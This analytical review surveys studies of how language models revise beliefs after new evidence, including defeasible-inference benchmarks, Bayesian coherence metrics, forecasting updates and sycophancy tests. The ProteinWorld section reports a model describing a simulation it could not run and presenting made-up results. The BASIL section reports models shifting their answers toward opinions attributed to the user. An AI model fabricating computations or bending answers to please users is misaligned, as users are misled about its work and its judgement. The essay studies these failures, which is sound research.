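Experimenters can avoid the problem of changing answers in Kim and colleagues' study by putting one statement in the prompt and asking only how probable it is, before and after adding a new sentence. They also have to know which way the probability should move. Some tests rely on people's judgement of each sentence, and others use artificial problems whose rules determine the direction.

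### Everyday scenes with labelled sentences

A conclusion is defeasible if it is reasonable on present information but further information could overturn it. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (2024) gives the example of a group of people performing on a stage. A reader would naturally conclude that they are performing for an audience, but would be less sure after learning that they are at a rehearsal. In 2020 Rudinger and colleagues built a dataset of such cases, δ-NLI. In its δ-SNLI part, the premise is an image caption, and the hypothesis is a statement that the caption neither establishes nor rules out. People wrote further sentences to make the hypothesis more or less likely.

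Jhang took 240 premise-hypothesis pairs from δ-SNLI, each with one strengthening and one weakening sentence. One prompt gives the caption and asks how likely the hypothesis is, which yields the prior. Another adds a line beginning "Here is something else you learned" and yields the posterior. Every prompt starts a new conversation, so the model never has its earlier figure in front of it. Jhang ran this on 15 configurations, meaning a model together with its settings and the way of calling it. Two small models running locally got all 240 pairs and the other 13 configurations got 120. (The experiment also has versions that attribute the new sentence to an unnamed person or ask for five estimates instead of one. The figures below come from neither.)

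Each of the 15 configurations moved in the labelled direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. Jhang had decided beforehand that a movement of less than five points would be too small to matter, and every configuration's average was clearly above that.

Results on single items are less consistent. In one item, the hypothesis is that someone playing a blue guitar is practising briefly before a concert, and a sentence meant to strengthen it puts the guitarist on a stage. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the hypothesis 95% without this sentence and 10% with it. Qwen2.5-7B went from 70% to 30%. None of the five configurations that Jhang classes as frontier models moved the wrong way.

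Whether the stage confirms the hypothesis depends on what else the guitarist might be doing. Suppose the prior for practising is 0.30, and that people are on a stage 70% of the time when practising before a concert, 95% of the time when performing and never when playing at home. If performing has a prior of 0.30 and playing at home 0.40, learning about the stage raises the probability of practising to 0.42. If performing has a prior of 0.60 and playing at home 0.10, the same sentence lowers it to 0.27. The label is correct under the first set of assumptions, while the two small models' answers move in the right direction under the second. The size of Qwen3.5-4B's drop, from 95% to 10%, is harder to defend. It requires a likelihood ratio of about 1/171, which means a guitarist who was not practising would have to be 171 times as likely to be on a stage as one who was.

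### Averages and single sentences

The table shows how seven of the configurations responded when the prompt stated the new sentence as a fact and asked for a single probability. The last three columns give shares of all sentences, both strengthening and weakening.

| Model | Average change, strengthening | Average change, weakening | Moved the right way | Moved the wrong way | Did not move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
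| Qwen3-8B | +15.9 | −21.3 | 66% | 15% | 20% |
| OLMo-2-7B | +14.4 | −25.6 | 55% | 16% | 29% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | +25.9 | −24.7 | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | +17.8 | −17.3 | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | +25.4 | −18.6 | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | +26.9 | −26.4 | 80% | 6% | 13% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | +27.9 | −28.7 | 85% | 5% | 10% |

OLMo-2-7B's probabilities moved an average of 20 points in the labelled direction, but the model responded correctly to little more than half of the sentences. Its response to any one new fact is therefore much less dependable than the average suggests.

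Some of the movements in the wrong direction are probably due to wrong labels. Rudinger and colleagues had other people check the sentences, and they judged about 8.9% of those labelled weakening to be strengthening. People who classified δ-SNLI sentences by direction agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time. Jhang checked 20 further sentences without seeing their labels, agreed with the labels on 17, judged two to have no effect and put one in the opposite direction. On a few items, 12 or 13 of the 15 configurations moved against the label, and in those cases the label is more likely to be wrong than the models. Among sentences that changed a model's probability at all, Qwen3-8B moved in the labelled direction on 82%, OLMo-2-7B on 77% and gpt-6.1-sol on 90%. These rates are not far from the 83.6% for people, although classifying a sentence is a different task from giving two probabilities.

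Random variation accounts for more of the wrong-way movements. When Jhang put the same question to a model twice, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 7.7 for OLMo-2-7B and 2.3 for gpt-6.1-sol. Depending on the configuration, between 45% and 77% of the wrong-way movements were ten points or less, so in the small models many of them could have occurred without the new sentence. The cases of no movement are ambiguous too. Models tend to give round numbers, and one that writes "70%" both times may have shifted slightly in response to the sentence and then rounded to the same number.

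The experiment has no irrelevant sentences. This has little effect on the main score, because any shift common to both posteriors cancels out, but it matters more for the separate figures. OLMo-2-7B's answer rose by 14.4 points after strengthening sentences and fell by 25.6 after weakening ones, which could mean that the model is more sensitive to weakening evidence. The same figures would result if any extra sentence lowered its answer by 5.6 points and the content then moved it 20 points up or down. Adding a few sentences with no bearing on the hypothesis would distinguish the two explanations and also test the irrelevance condition.

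Researchers could collect people's probabilities for these scenes and compare the size of their updates with the models', but people may update badly too.

### Retracting a conclusion

Older experiments mostly collect verdicts rather than probabilities. Many derive from the suppression task, which the psychologist Ruth Byrne devised in 1989. Participants read that a woman has an essay to finish, and that if she has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library. Most conclude that she will study late. But *Cognitive Argumentation and the Suppression Task* (2020) recounts that only 38% drew this conclusion when they had also read that she will study late if the library stays open. This extra conditional reminds readers of a requirement that might not be met, without contradicting the other statements.

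*Belief Revision* (2024) turned this task into a dataset for language models, Belief-R. The model first draws the conclusion from two premises and then gets a third. In some items the third premise adds a requirement, as the library's opening hours do, and the model should now say that she may or may not study late. In others it gives another reason for studying late, such as a textbook to read, and the model should keep its conclusion. If researchers report the two scores separately, the dataset can identify both models that never revise their conclusions, which fail on the first kind of item, and models that revise them after any new premise, which fail on the second.

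In later work, *DeltaLogic* makes a minimal edit to a set of premises and tests whether models can tell if the earlier conclusion should stand. *AGM-Bench* tests models against the postulates of AGM, a classical theory of rational belief revision. One of these postulates, Success, requires a reasoner to accept any new information, which is a poor rule when the source is often wrong.

### Conversations with verified answers

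*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses 900 computer-generated conversations with 18,390 questions. Generating the conversations lets a program work out the correct answer after every new fact. The objects have invented names, so a model can't answer from memory.

In the "default reasoning" conversations, the model might be told that tools are generally made of titanium and that the Zibber is a tool. It should then answer yes when asked whether the Zibber is made of titanium. If it is later told that the Zibber is an exception, it should change its answer to no. In the "inheritance" conversations, a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless a statement blocks it. In both kinds of conversation, the model answers yes, no or unknown after each new fact. In the default conversations, it also classifies the fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect.

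To look for confirmation bias, Sadhu and colleagues took the turns on which the model's own previous answer was "yes" and compared its accuracy after a supporting fact with its accuracy after an opposing one. They tested nine models, one of them with and without extended reasoning. Here are the accuracies for five of the models, in per cent:

| Model | Default, supporting | Default, opposing | Inheritance, supporting | Inheritance, opposing |
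|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 89.9 | 53.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 93.5 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 91.8 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, extended reasoning | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.3 | 90.8 |

Sadhu and colleagues call the bias "near-universal" because the difference was statistically significant in 17 of 19 comparisons. One of those 17 is Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning on default conversations, where the gap is under one percentage point. Most of the other gaps are large, so models clearly mishandle opposing facts, but it is less clear that this is confirmation bias.

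### Bias, inertia or a strict answer key

A model that has just said "yes" can nearly always pass a supporting turn by repeating "yes", but it can pass an opposing turn only by changing its answer. A program that ignored every new fact and repeated its last answer would therefore score close to 100% on supporting turns and 0% on opposing turns, even though it has no preference for evidence that supports its answer. GPT-5.1's scores on default conversations are close to this, at 97.0% on supporting turns and 3.5% on opposing turns.

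The comparison also leaves out turns where the model had answered "no" and the new fact should have changed its answer to "yes". These turns would separate two tendencies that otherwise look the same, because a model that resists evidence against its earlier answer would do badly on them, while a model that merely tends to say "yes" would do well.

Suppose that tools are generally made of titanium, that titanium objects generally float, and that the Zibber is a tool. Learning that the Zibber is not made of titanium removes the reason to think it floats, but gives no reason to think it sinks. Many careful readers would switch to "unknown", which is the correct answer in Belief-R when a new condition casts doubt on a conclusion. The rules that Sadhu and colleagues describe seem to treat a conclusion as defeated when a step in the reasoning behind it is blocked, which would make "no" the only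 correct answer. A model that withdrew its conclusion and answered "unknown" would then be counted as having failed to revise.

Sadhu and colleagues describe the wrong answers as cases of a model sticking to "yes", but for GPT-5-mini this seems inconsistent with another of their figures. They counted how often a model ended a series of questions about one hypothesis with the answer it began with, although the correct answer had changed. On default conversations, GPT-5-mini did so only 2% of the time, which would be unlikely if it had kept saying "yes" on about 80% of the opposing turns. Both figures would make sense if it often switched to "unknown". Llama-3.1-70B gave "unknown" so often that Sadhu and colleagues list this as a separate failing. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning ended with their first answer 43% and 48% of the time, so sticking to "yes" is a better explanation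 for their errors. Counting how many wrong answers were "yes" and how many were "unknown" would settle the question.

The same count would help with a more striking claim, that some models detect that a fact weakens the hypothesis but don't use this in their answers. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the opposing facts as weakening, but got only 20.3% of its answers right on the same turns. However, a model can reply "this weakens the hypothesis" and "unknown" without contradiction. Because a model might also choose the label to suit the answer it had just given, Sadhu and colleagues reran six models with the label question first. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling the opposing facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and most of the others also fell sharply. The gap between supporting and opposing facts stayed about the same or grew. Sadhu and colleagues therefore qualified the claim for several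 models. The six did not include GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, which had shown the largest discrepancies.

Some default conversations include two experts, one known to be more reliable. If the better expert speaks first and the other then disagrees, the correct answer in the key is that the disagreement has no effect. This is reasonable if the ranking is absolute, but not if reliability is a matter of degree. Starting from 0.50, a "yes" from an expert who is right 90% of the time raises the credence to 0.90, and a "no" from one who is right 70% of the time lowers it to 0.79. The verdict is still "yes", but the second report has weakened the hypothesis, and a model would lose a mark for giving that answer.

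### Irrelevant facts in the same conversations

Unlike δ-SNLI, these conversations include facts that should not change the answer, such as a statement about a neighbouring branch of the family tree. On these turns, Llama-3.1-8B switched to a wrong answer 36% of the time in the easier inheritance conversations and 32% in the harder ones. The rates for Llama-3.1-70B were 15% and 8%, and every other model stayed below 6%. A low rate doesn't always mean a model is accurate, because it may be keeping an answer that was already wrong. Gemma-4-E4B, a small model from Google, rarely switched but was right on only 31% to 45% of these turns.

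Sadhu and colleagues go further and argue that irrelevant facts move most models at least as much as relevant ones do. They measure how far the probability a model gives to the correct answer has shifted since the start of the conversation. But a relevant fact changes which answer is correct. A perfect reasoner would give probability 1 to "yes" while "yes" was correct and probability 1 to "no" afterwards, so its measured shift would be zero. A model that ignored the fact and stayed certain of "yes" would show the largest possible shift. The measure has the same flaw as a confidence score for an answer that can change, and tracking the probability of "yes" throughout would remove it.

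### Why everyday scenes show no such resistance

Jhang's experiment does not suggest that models generally resist disconfirming evidence. Such resistance should have made them move less after weakening sentences than after strengthening ones, but only claude-sonnet-5.5 clearly showed this pattern among the seven configurations in the first table. The two small local models moved more after weakening sentences, and the other four moved by nearly equal amounts after both kinds.

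One possible reason is commitment to earlier answers. In Sadhu and colleagues' conversations, the model's earlier "yes" is part of the prompt for its next answer, and language models tend to continue a text consistently. Jhang's experiment has no earlier answer. But commitment can't be the whole explanation, because the inheritance conversations also contain the model's earlier answers, and GPT-5-mini still got 99.7% of the opposing turns right in them. An experimenter could measure the effect of commitment by putting all the facts so far into a single fresh prompt, without the model's earlier answers, and comparing the results. Another check would be to insert a "no" that the model never gave.

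The two experiments also differ in what counts as unwelcome evidence. In δ-SNLI, a strengthening sentence supports the hypothesis however likely the model first thought it was. If the model's prior is 20%, that sentence goes against its opinion. Averages over all items mix such cases with those in which the model already favoured the hypothesis, so a bias towards its own opinion could cancel out. Sorting the items by prior would help, but the limits of the scale would still complicate the comparison, since a figure of 90% can fall by 90 points but rise by only 10.

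Resistance to new evidence may also look different when measured by probabilities rather than verdicts. A model that goes from 90% to 60% after a weakening sentence has responded to it, but would say "yes" both times if it had to answer yes or no. The everyday sentences also bear on the hypothesis fairly directly, whereas a fact in the artificial conversations may be several steps away from the question. In the inheritance conversations, each extra step between the new fact and the question lowered Gemma-4-31B's probability for the correct answer by about six points, and Llama-3.1-8B's by about seven.

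Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on opposing default turns from 30.7% to 87.3%. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but it scored 20.3%. If many of GPT-5-mini's errors came from switching to "unknown", the gap may reflect differences in how the two models understood the question more than in how they update.

### Which belief to give up

Evidence can also conflict with several beliefs taken together without showing which of them is false. Suppose I believe that everyone on the night shift has a key and that Sam is on the night shift, then learn that Sam has no key. Either not everyone on the night shift has a key, or Sam isn't on the night shift.

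Under Bayes' theorem, how far each belief should fall depends on the priors. Suppose the rule has a prior of 0.90, the belief that Sam is on the night shift has a prior of 0.80, and the two are independent. The missing key rules out the case in which both are true, which had probability 0.72. If the key is equally likely to be missing in each of the remaining cases, credence in the rule falls to 0.18/0.28, or 0.64, and credence that Sam is on the night shift falls to 0.08/0.28, or 0.29. The belief about Sam falls about twice as many points, though it started only slightly lower. So the correct update on one fixed statement can depend on how confident the model was in another statement that the experimenter never asked about.

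According to *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?* (2025), people look for an explanation when their beliefs conflict, and may change more of them than strict consistency requires. Jhang describes a 2026 experiment by Vasileiou and colleagues that compares people with three frontier models on everyday scenarios consisting of a rule, an instance and a counterexample. The models revised the rule, rather than doubting the instance, about as often as people did, but they almost never extended the revision to related beliefs. For example, someone who stops believing that all the night staff have keys should probably also be less sure that they all know the alarm code. A model could revise the first belief sensibly, leave the second unchanged, and still get full marks on a before-and-after test of the first.

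## Tests of the size of updates against Bayes' theorem

The labels in Jhang's experiment show which way a probability should move, but not how far. To judge the size of an update, an experimenter needs a correct posterior to compare with the model's. The experimenter can ask the model for its prior and likelihoods and calculate a posterior from them with Bayes' theorem. This tests coherence, meaning whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other. Alternatively, the experimenter can write a problem that states every probability needed to calculate the posterior.

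The same answer can pass one test and fail the other. In the library example, the prior probability that the library is open is 0.30. If a model gives lit windows a probability of 0.60 when the library is open and 0.40 when it is closed, its likelihood ratio is 1.5 and its posterior should be 0.39. An answer of 0.39 is therefore coherent. But if the prompt stated that the lights are on 80% of the time when the library is open and 20% when it is closed, the correct posterior is 0.63 and the model's answer is much too low.

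Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, asked whether language models could count as "epistemic agents", with coherent degrees of belief that they revise rationally. Their models, which were far smaller than today's, were inconsistent at first but became more coherent after further training on text the models had generated.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

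Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested coherence using token probabilities. Their material consists of short texts in which a speaker states a preference. In one set, the hypotheses are novelists who might be the speaker's favourite author, and one piece of evidence is that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". They took three measurements, each from a fresh prompt:

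1. For the prior, they measured the probability of each novelist's name after the words "My favourite author is".
2. For the likelihood, they put the name in the text first and measured the probability of the words "social observers".
3. For the posterior, they put the preference in the text first and measured the probability of each name again.

Nobody can list every possible favourite author, so they compared two hypotheses at a time. For hypotheses $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$, the update that Bayes' theorem requires is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and the update that the model makes is the change in its log odds:

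$$\Delta_{\text{expected}} = \log \frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{observed}} = \log \frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log \frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}.$$

In a coherent model the two are equal. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation between them over all combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation:

$$\text{BCC} = \text{Corr}(\Delta_{\text{expected}}, \Delta_{\text{observed}}).$$

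Suppose a model initially gives Jane Austen a probability of 0.02 and William Shakespeare 0.08, a ratio of 0.25. It gives "social observers" a probability of 0.0006 after Austen's name and 0.0001 after Shakespeare's. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the ratio between the names should rise to 1.5. When the preference for social observers comes first, however, the model gives Austen 0.03 and Shakespeare 0.04, a ratio of 0.75. In natural logarithms, the expected update is 1.79 and the observed update is 1.10, which is in the right direction but only about 60% as large as it should be.

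Imran and colleagues collected 6,460 such pairs of updates for each model. The models came from five families and were all base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as chatbots. The table shows a small and a large model from each family. The gradient is the slope of a line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones. A perfectly coherent model would have a gradient of 1.

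| Family | Parameters (billions) | Updates in the expected direction | Gradient | BCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 64.4% | 0.351 | 0.477 |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 67.9% | 0.329 | 0.595 |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 63.7% | 0.340 | 0.505 |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 73.7% | 0.396 | 0.681 |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 70.4% | 0.295 | 0.594 |
| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 74.3% | 0.352 | 0.688 |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 73.8% | 0.381 | 0.658 |
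| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 74.7% | 0.457 | 0.739 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 74.3% | 0.390 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 75.8% | 0.482 | 0.743 |

The BCC rises with model size. Across all the models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. It also correlated significantly with scores on four of six standard tests of ability, including difficult science questions and competition mathematics. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found no gain in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Imran and colleagues suspect this was because Fluri's group measured error rather than correlation.

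A model can score as incoherent on this test without making a reasoning mistake. The likelihood comes from a text that names the author first, and the posterior from a text that states the preference first. The order of the two facts makes no difference in Bayes' theorem, but people may write them in one order more often than the other. A model that predicted human writing perfectly would reproduce that difference and get a lower score because of it.

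### A perfect correlation for half the distance

A correlation is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, however shallow or steep. So a model that always moves half as far as it should in log odds has a perfect BCC. It would treat a likelihood ratio of 9 as 3, and go from 0.50 to 0.75 when it should reach 0.90. A model that always moves three times as far as it should also has a perfect BCC, and the same evidence would take it from 0.50 to above 0.998.

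A less accurate model can have a higher BCC. Suppose the expected updates are 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. Model A makes exactly half of each update, so its BCC is 1 and its mean squared error is 0.5. Model B's updates are 2.5, 0.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −2. Its mean squared error is lower, at 0.2, but its BCC is also lower, at 0.96, because its updates are not proportional to the expected ones.

The table therefore has to be read by gradient as well as BCC. The larger Falcon 3 model has a much higher BCC than the smallest GPT-2 (0.688 against 0.477), but their gradients are almost identical. The Falcon model's updates follow the expected ones more closely, but are no larger on average for evidence of the same strength. Even for the largest Qwen model, which has the best gradient, the value of 0.482 suggests that it updated about half as much as its own likelihoods required.

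I would treat that figure as a lower bound, because random error in the expected updates also lowers the gradient of a fitted line. Each expected update depends on the probability of one exact wording, and a word may suit one sentence better than another for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If these wording effects accounted for half the variance in the expected updates, a model that responded perfectly to the rest would have a gradient of 0.5. Imran and colleagues found lower gradients for less probable evidence texts, which fits this explanation, but they did not test it and list the apparent under-updating as unexplained.

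### Coherent but wrong

Imran and colleagues considered using the mean squared difference between expected and observed updates, but rejected it because it gives a perfect score to a useless model. If a model assigns every token the same probability, its likelihood ratios are all 1, so its expected and observed updates are both zero.

This is a reason not to score models on error alone, but it also shows a limit of coherence. The useless model is coherent, and a model that has the evidence backwards can be too. If a model gives lit windows a higher probability when the library is closed than when it is open, then to stay coherent it must lower its credence that the library is open after seeing the lights. Coherence constrains only how the probabilities relate to each other, so a coherent model's probabilities can all be wrong.

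Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared models' posteriors with those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. They found that some ways of having a model update came close to Bayes' theorem, while others worked more like rules of thumb, and that the rules of thumb often did better on the tasks. This can happen if a model's stated likelihoods are poor and its direct judgement of the answer is better, because forcing the posterior to agree with the likelihoods would then make it worse.

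### Basic probability rules on forecasting questions

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used both standards, but first checked whether models' answers obey elementary rules of probability. They used questions about future events from the ForecastBench collection to build ten scenarios for each of three rules. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. An event can't be more probable than a broader event that includes it. Two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability.

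Asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a 50% chance that a Democrat would win the 2028 US presidential election and a 55% chance that somebody else would. A person who treated these figures as fair prices for bets paying $1 would spend $1.05 on both bets and get back $1 whoever won. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. Gemini also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%.

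When the questions were split across separate conversations, nearly every combination of model and rule had a violation rate above 50%. Asking the questions one after another in the same conversation reduced violations to three of the 30 scenarios for Gemini-2.5-Pro and one for Gemma-4-31B. The third model, Qwen-2.5-32B, also improved.

The 50% figure is hard to interpret because Filbry and colleagues counted any deviation, however small, as a violation. They also generated answers with some randomness, so a model might have failed the equal-descriptions test even with identical wording. Some items are faulty too. In one pair, the questions are whether Elon Musk will be removed as head of Tesla before 2027 and whether he will still hold the job on 1 January 2027. He could resign, so the two probabilities need not add up to 1. Another pair is equivalent only if courts "blocking" a postal rule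 means "striking it down", but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down.

The improvement within one conversation may also be simple arithmetic, since a model that has just written 0.35 for an event can subtract it from 1 to get 0.65 for the negation. This shows that the model can apply the rule, but not whether 0.35 was a stable estimate. Either setup can therefore distort experiments on updating. Separate conversations add inconsistency unrelated to the evidence, while a shared conversation lets the model adjust its posterior to look reasonable beside its prior.

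### Problems with an exact answer

Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of classification problems, to compare models with an exact calculation. The prompt lists fictional proteins and describes how a measurable attribute varies within each one. The model chooses a measurement, receives the result and gives a probability for each protein. Because the proteins are fictional, a model can't rely on anything it learned in training.

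In one example, four proteins each have a prior of 0.25, and the measured value of an attribute is −1.47. The attribute follows a bell curve in each protein. For Xylocorein, the curve has a mean of −0.78 and a variance of 0.43, so the probability density at the measured value is 0.354. For Nebulase, the mean is 0.94 and the variance is 0.81, so the density is 0.012. The other two proteins are practically impossible. The likelihood ratio of Xylocorein to Nebulase is about 29, and the exact posteriors are 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase.

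With its reasoning mode on, Gemma-4-31B wrote out this calculation and got exactly these figures. Without reasoning, it correctly excluded the two impossible proteins but gave Xylocorein 0.643 and Nebulase 0.357. This ratio of 1.8 would fit far weaker evidence than the evidence that actually separated the two.

Without reasoning, all five models tested on the simple version of ProteinWorld (Qwen-2.5-32B, Phi-4, Qwen-3.6-35B-A3B and two versions of Gemma 4) gave probabilities far from the exact posteriors. On average, they gave the true protein at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian did. Part of that gap comes from differences in the measurements, because the ideal Bayesian chose its own. With reasoning, the three newer models came close to the exact posteriors however many measurements they had seen, up to the maximum of six. Most of the remaining errors were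 arithmetic mistakes or cases where the model ran out of tokens before finishing.

Filbry and colleagues also tested coherence with a game of Twenty Questions about animals. They worked out the posterior a model should reach from its own estimates of the answer to each question for each animal. Reasoning improved coherence here too, and Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly coherent for up to ten questions.

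In a harder version of ProteinWorld, the attributes depend on one another and no simple formula gives the likelihoods. The usual solution is to estimate them by simulating many random cases. Here are Gemini-2.5-Pro's posteriors for one such problem, again starting from 0.25 for each protein:

| Protein | Exact method (by simulation) | Reasoning only | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.372 |
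| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.266 |

The evidence was weak and should have moved the probabilities only a little. When Gemini could not run code, it described a simulation it had no way to run, reported made-up results and gave one protein a probability of 85% when it should have been 26%. When it could run Python, it wrote a correct simulation and nearly matched the reference.

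These results show that a current model can apply Bayes' theorem when the prompt supplies the probabilities, but not how well it can estimate those probabilities itself. Newspaper articles don't state how likely their contents would be to appear if the claim were false, so a model could score perfectly in ProteinWorld and still misjudge the strength of ordinary evidence.

The main score also can't settle whether the models without reasoning moved too little or too much. Filbry and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

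$$\text{KL} = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the exact posterior for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's. Suppose the prior is 0.50 and the exact posterior is 0.80. A model that stops at 0.60 and one that goes on to 0.93 both score about 0.09.

### Updates after a user's opinion

When a user tells a model what outcome they expect, their opinion may be evidence, and it may be reasonable for the model to shift towards it. Sycophancy is shifting further than is reasonable in order to agree with the user. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reasonable shifts from sycophantic ones. Models predicted how a conversation would end, judged whether an action was moral, and judged whether an action was acceptable in a given country.

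For an outcome $X$ and evidence $E$, they asked the model for its prior, its posterior and both likelihoods. They then used Bayes' theorem to calculate $P^*$, the posterior the model should have given based on its own prior and likelihoods.

They also obtained the model's posterior under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named stranger who believes $X$, and with the user saying "I believe" $X$. They measured sycophancy as the change in log odds from one condition to another. If the posterior is 0.70 with no opinion, 0.75 with the stranger's opinion and 0.85 with the user's, the stranger's opinion added 0.25 to the log odds, and attributing the opinion to the user instead added another 0.64.

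Switching from stranger to user significantly raised the log odds in all six models when they gave a single written probability. The average increase ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, Meta's smallest model in the test. These increases would move a probability of 0.50 to 0.52 and 0.76, respectively.

Using the stranger as a control makes sense only if the user's opinion is no more informative than a stranger's. This may be false if, for instance, the user took part in the conversation whose ending the model has to predict. The comparison with $P^*$ has a related problem, because the calculation of $P^*$ includes the evidence $E$ but not the opinion, which in effect gives the opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. Any shift caused by the opinion is therefore measured against a fixed target. To allow for a reasonable shift, the experimenters could ask the model how likely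 the user would be to hold this opinion if $X$ were true and if $X$ were false, and include both answers in the calculation.

Atwell and colleagues report that sycophancy increases error in cases of over-updating and usually reduces it in cases of under-updating. The increase follows from their definitions. They class a case as over-updating when the model's posterior is already above $P^*$, and as sycophantic when the opinion raises the posterior further, which must increase the error. In cases of under-updating, the posterior starts below $P^*$, so raising it reduces the error unless it ends up further above $P^*$ than it was below.

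Atwell and colleagues' use of "over-updating" can also mislead, because they apply it to any answer above the posterior that the model's likelihoods imply. Suppose a model's prior is 0.60, its likelihoods imply a posterior of 0.40 and it answers 0.50. It has moved half as far as it should in probability points, but this counts as an over-update. Such cases arise only when evidence lowers the probability of $X$. Atwell and colleagues meant most of their evidence to raise it, but they acknowledge that some of it may not have.

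Their most useful result on the size of updates is that the models were very incoherent even when the user gave no opinion. In that condition, the root-mean-square gap between a model's posterior and $P^*$ ranged from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral 7B. Adding the user's opinion raised or lowered these figures by at most 0.06.

Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B to give posteriors closer to $P^*$. Fine-tuning on the model's own most coherent answers cut the extra shift towards the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift towards the stranger rose from about zero to 0.66.

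### Forecasters' revisions as a yardstick

Nobody can calculate exactly how much a news story should change a forecast about the future. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) therefore used human forecasters as the standard. Their test, EvolveCast, contains 1,613 pairs of a yes/no question and a news item. The questions come from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts into a running community prediction. A model gives a probability as of the day the question opened and then, with the headline in the prompt, another as of the day of the news. Yuan and colleagues compared the change in the model's probability with the change in the community prediction.

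The tests covered six small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, three of them trained to reason. When the models wrote probabilities, they moved them in the same direction as the forecasters (up, down or not at all) only 22% to 35% of the time. Agreement was higher when the reasoning models were asked directly which way the news should move the forecast, if at all, with 47% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 8-billion one.

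Some of the disagreement is due to the scale. The models had to answer with a whole number from 1 to 10, but any change in the forecasters' figure counted as movement. If that figure went from 61% to 63%, a model that answered 6 both times was counted as wrong, although it could not express so small a change.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models' shifts are "heavily underresponsive", but their error measure, the mean squared difference between the model's change and the forecasters' change, doesn't support this. If the forecasters move up by 10 points, a model that doesn't change and one that moves up by 20 have the same error. The average sizes of the models' and forecasters' changes would show whether the models underreact, but Yuan and colleagues don't report them.

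The forecasters' changes are also an imperfect target because they reflect everything that happened between the two dates, while the model is given only one headline. A model that responded perfectly to that headline might still change its forecast less than the forecasters did. However, error rose slightly in all three models that were given all the retrieved news items from the period.

Another distortion works in the opposite direction. Yuan and colleagues converted the community's probability $P$ into a confidence score with a formula that gives 0.50 when $P$ is 0.50 but only 0.70 when $P$ is 0.90. They did not apply this formula to the models' figures. A model that exactly copied the community's move from 50% to 90% would therefore appear to have moved twice as far as the forecasters.

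### Too little or too much

Imran and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of under-updating. They found gradients below 1 in every model, though noise probably exaggerates the shortfall. Atwell and colleagues found posteriors on both sides of the target in the same models. In Filbry and colleagues' examples, Gemma moved too little on strong evidence and Gemini moved too much on weak evidence.

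The studies also seem to conflict on model size. Imran and colleagues found that coherence rises steadily with size, whereas Atwell and colleagues found little effect. Both may be right, because a correlation can rise without average error falling. The two groups also tested different kinds of model, and one used token probabilities while the other used written percentages.

A model could both under-update and over-update if it made the same update whatever the strength of the evidence. Suppose it starts at 0.50 and always goes to 0.70 after confirming evidence and to 0.30 after disconfirming evidence. It moves too far when the correct posterior is 0.60, and not far enough when the correct posterior is 0.95. If half the evidence has each of these strengths, and confirming and disconfirming evidence are equally common, the model's BCC is 0.80 and its gradient is 0.32. A model that ignores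 the strength of evidence would therefore have a higher BCC than any model in the table, and a gradient close to theirs.

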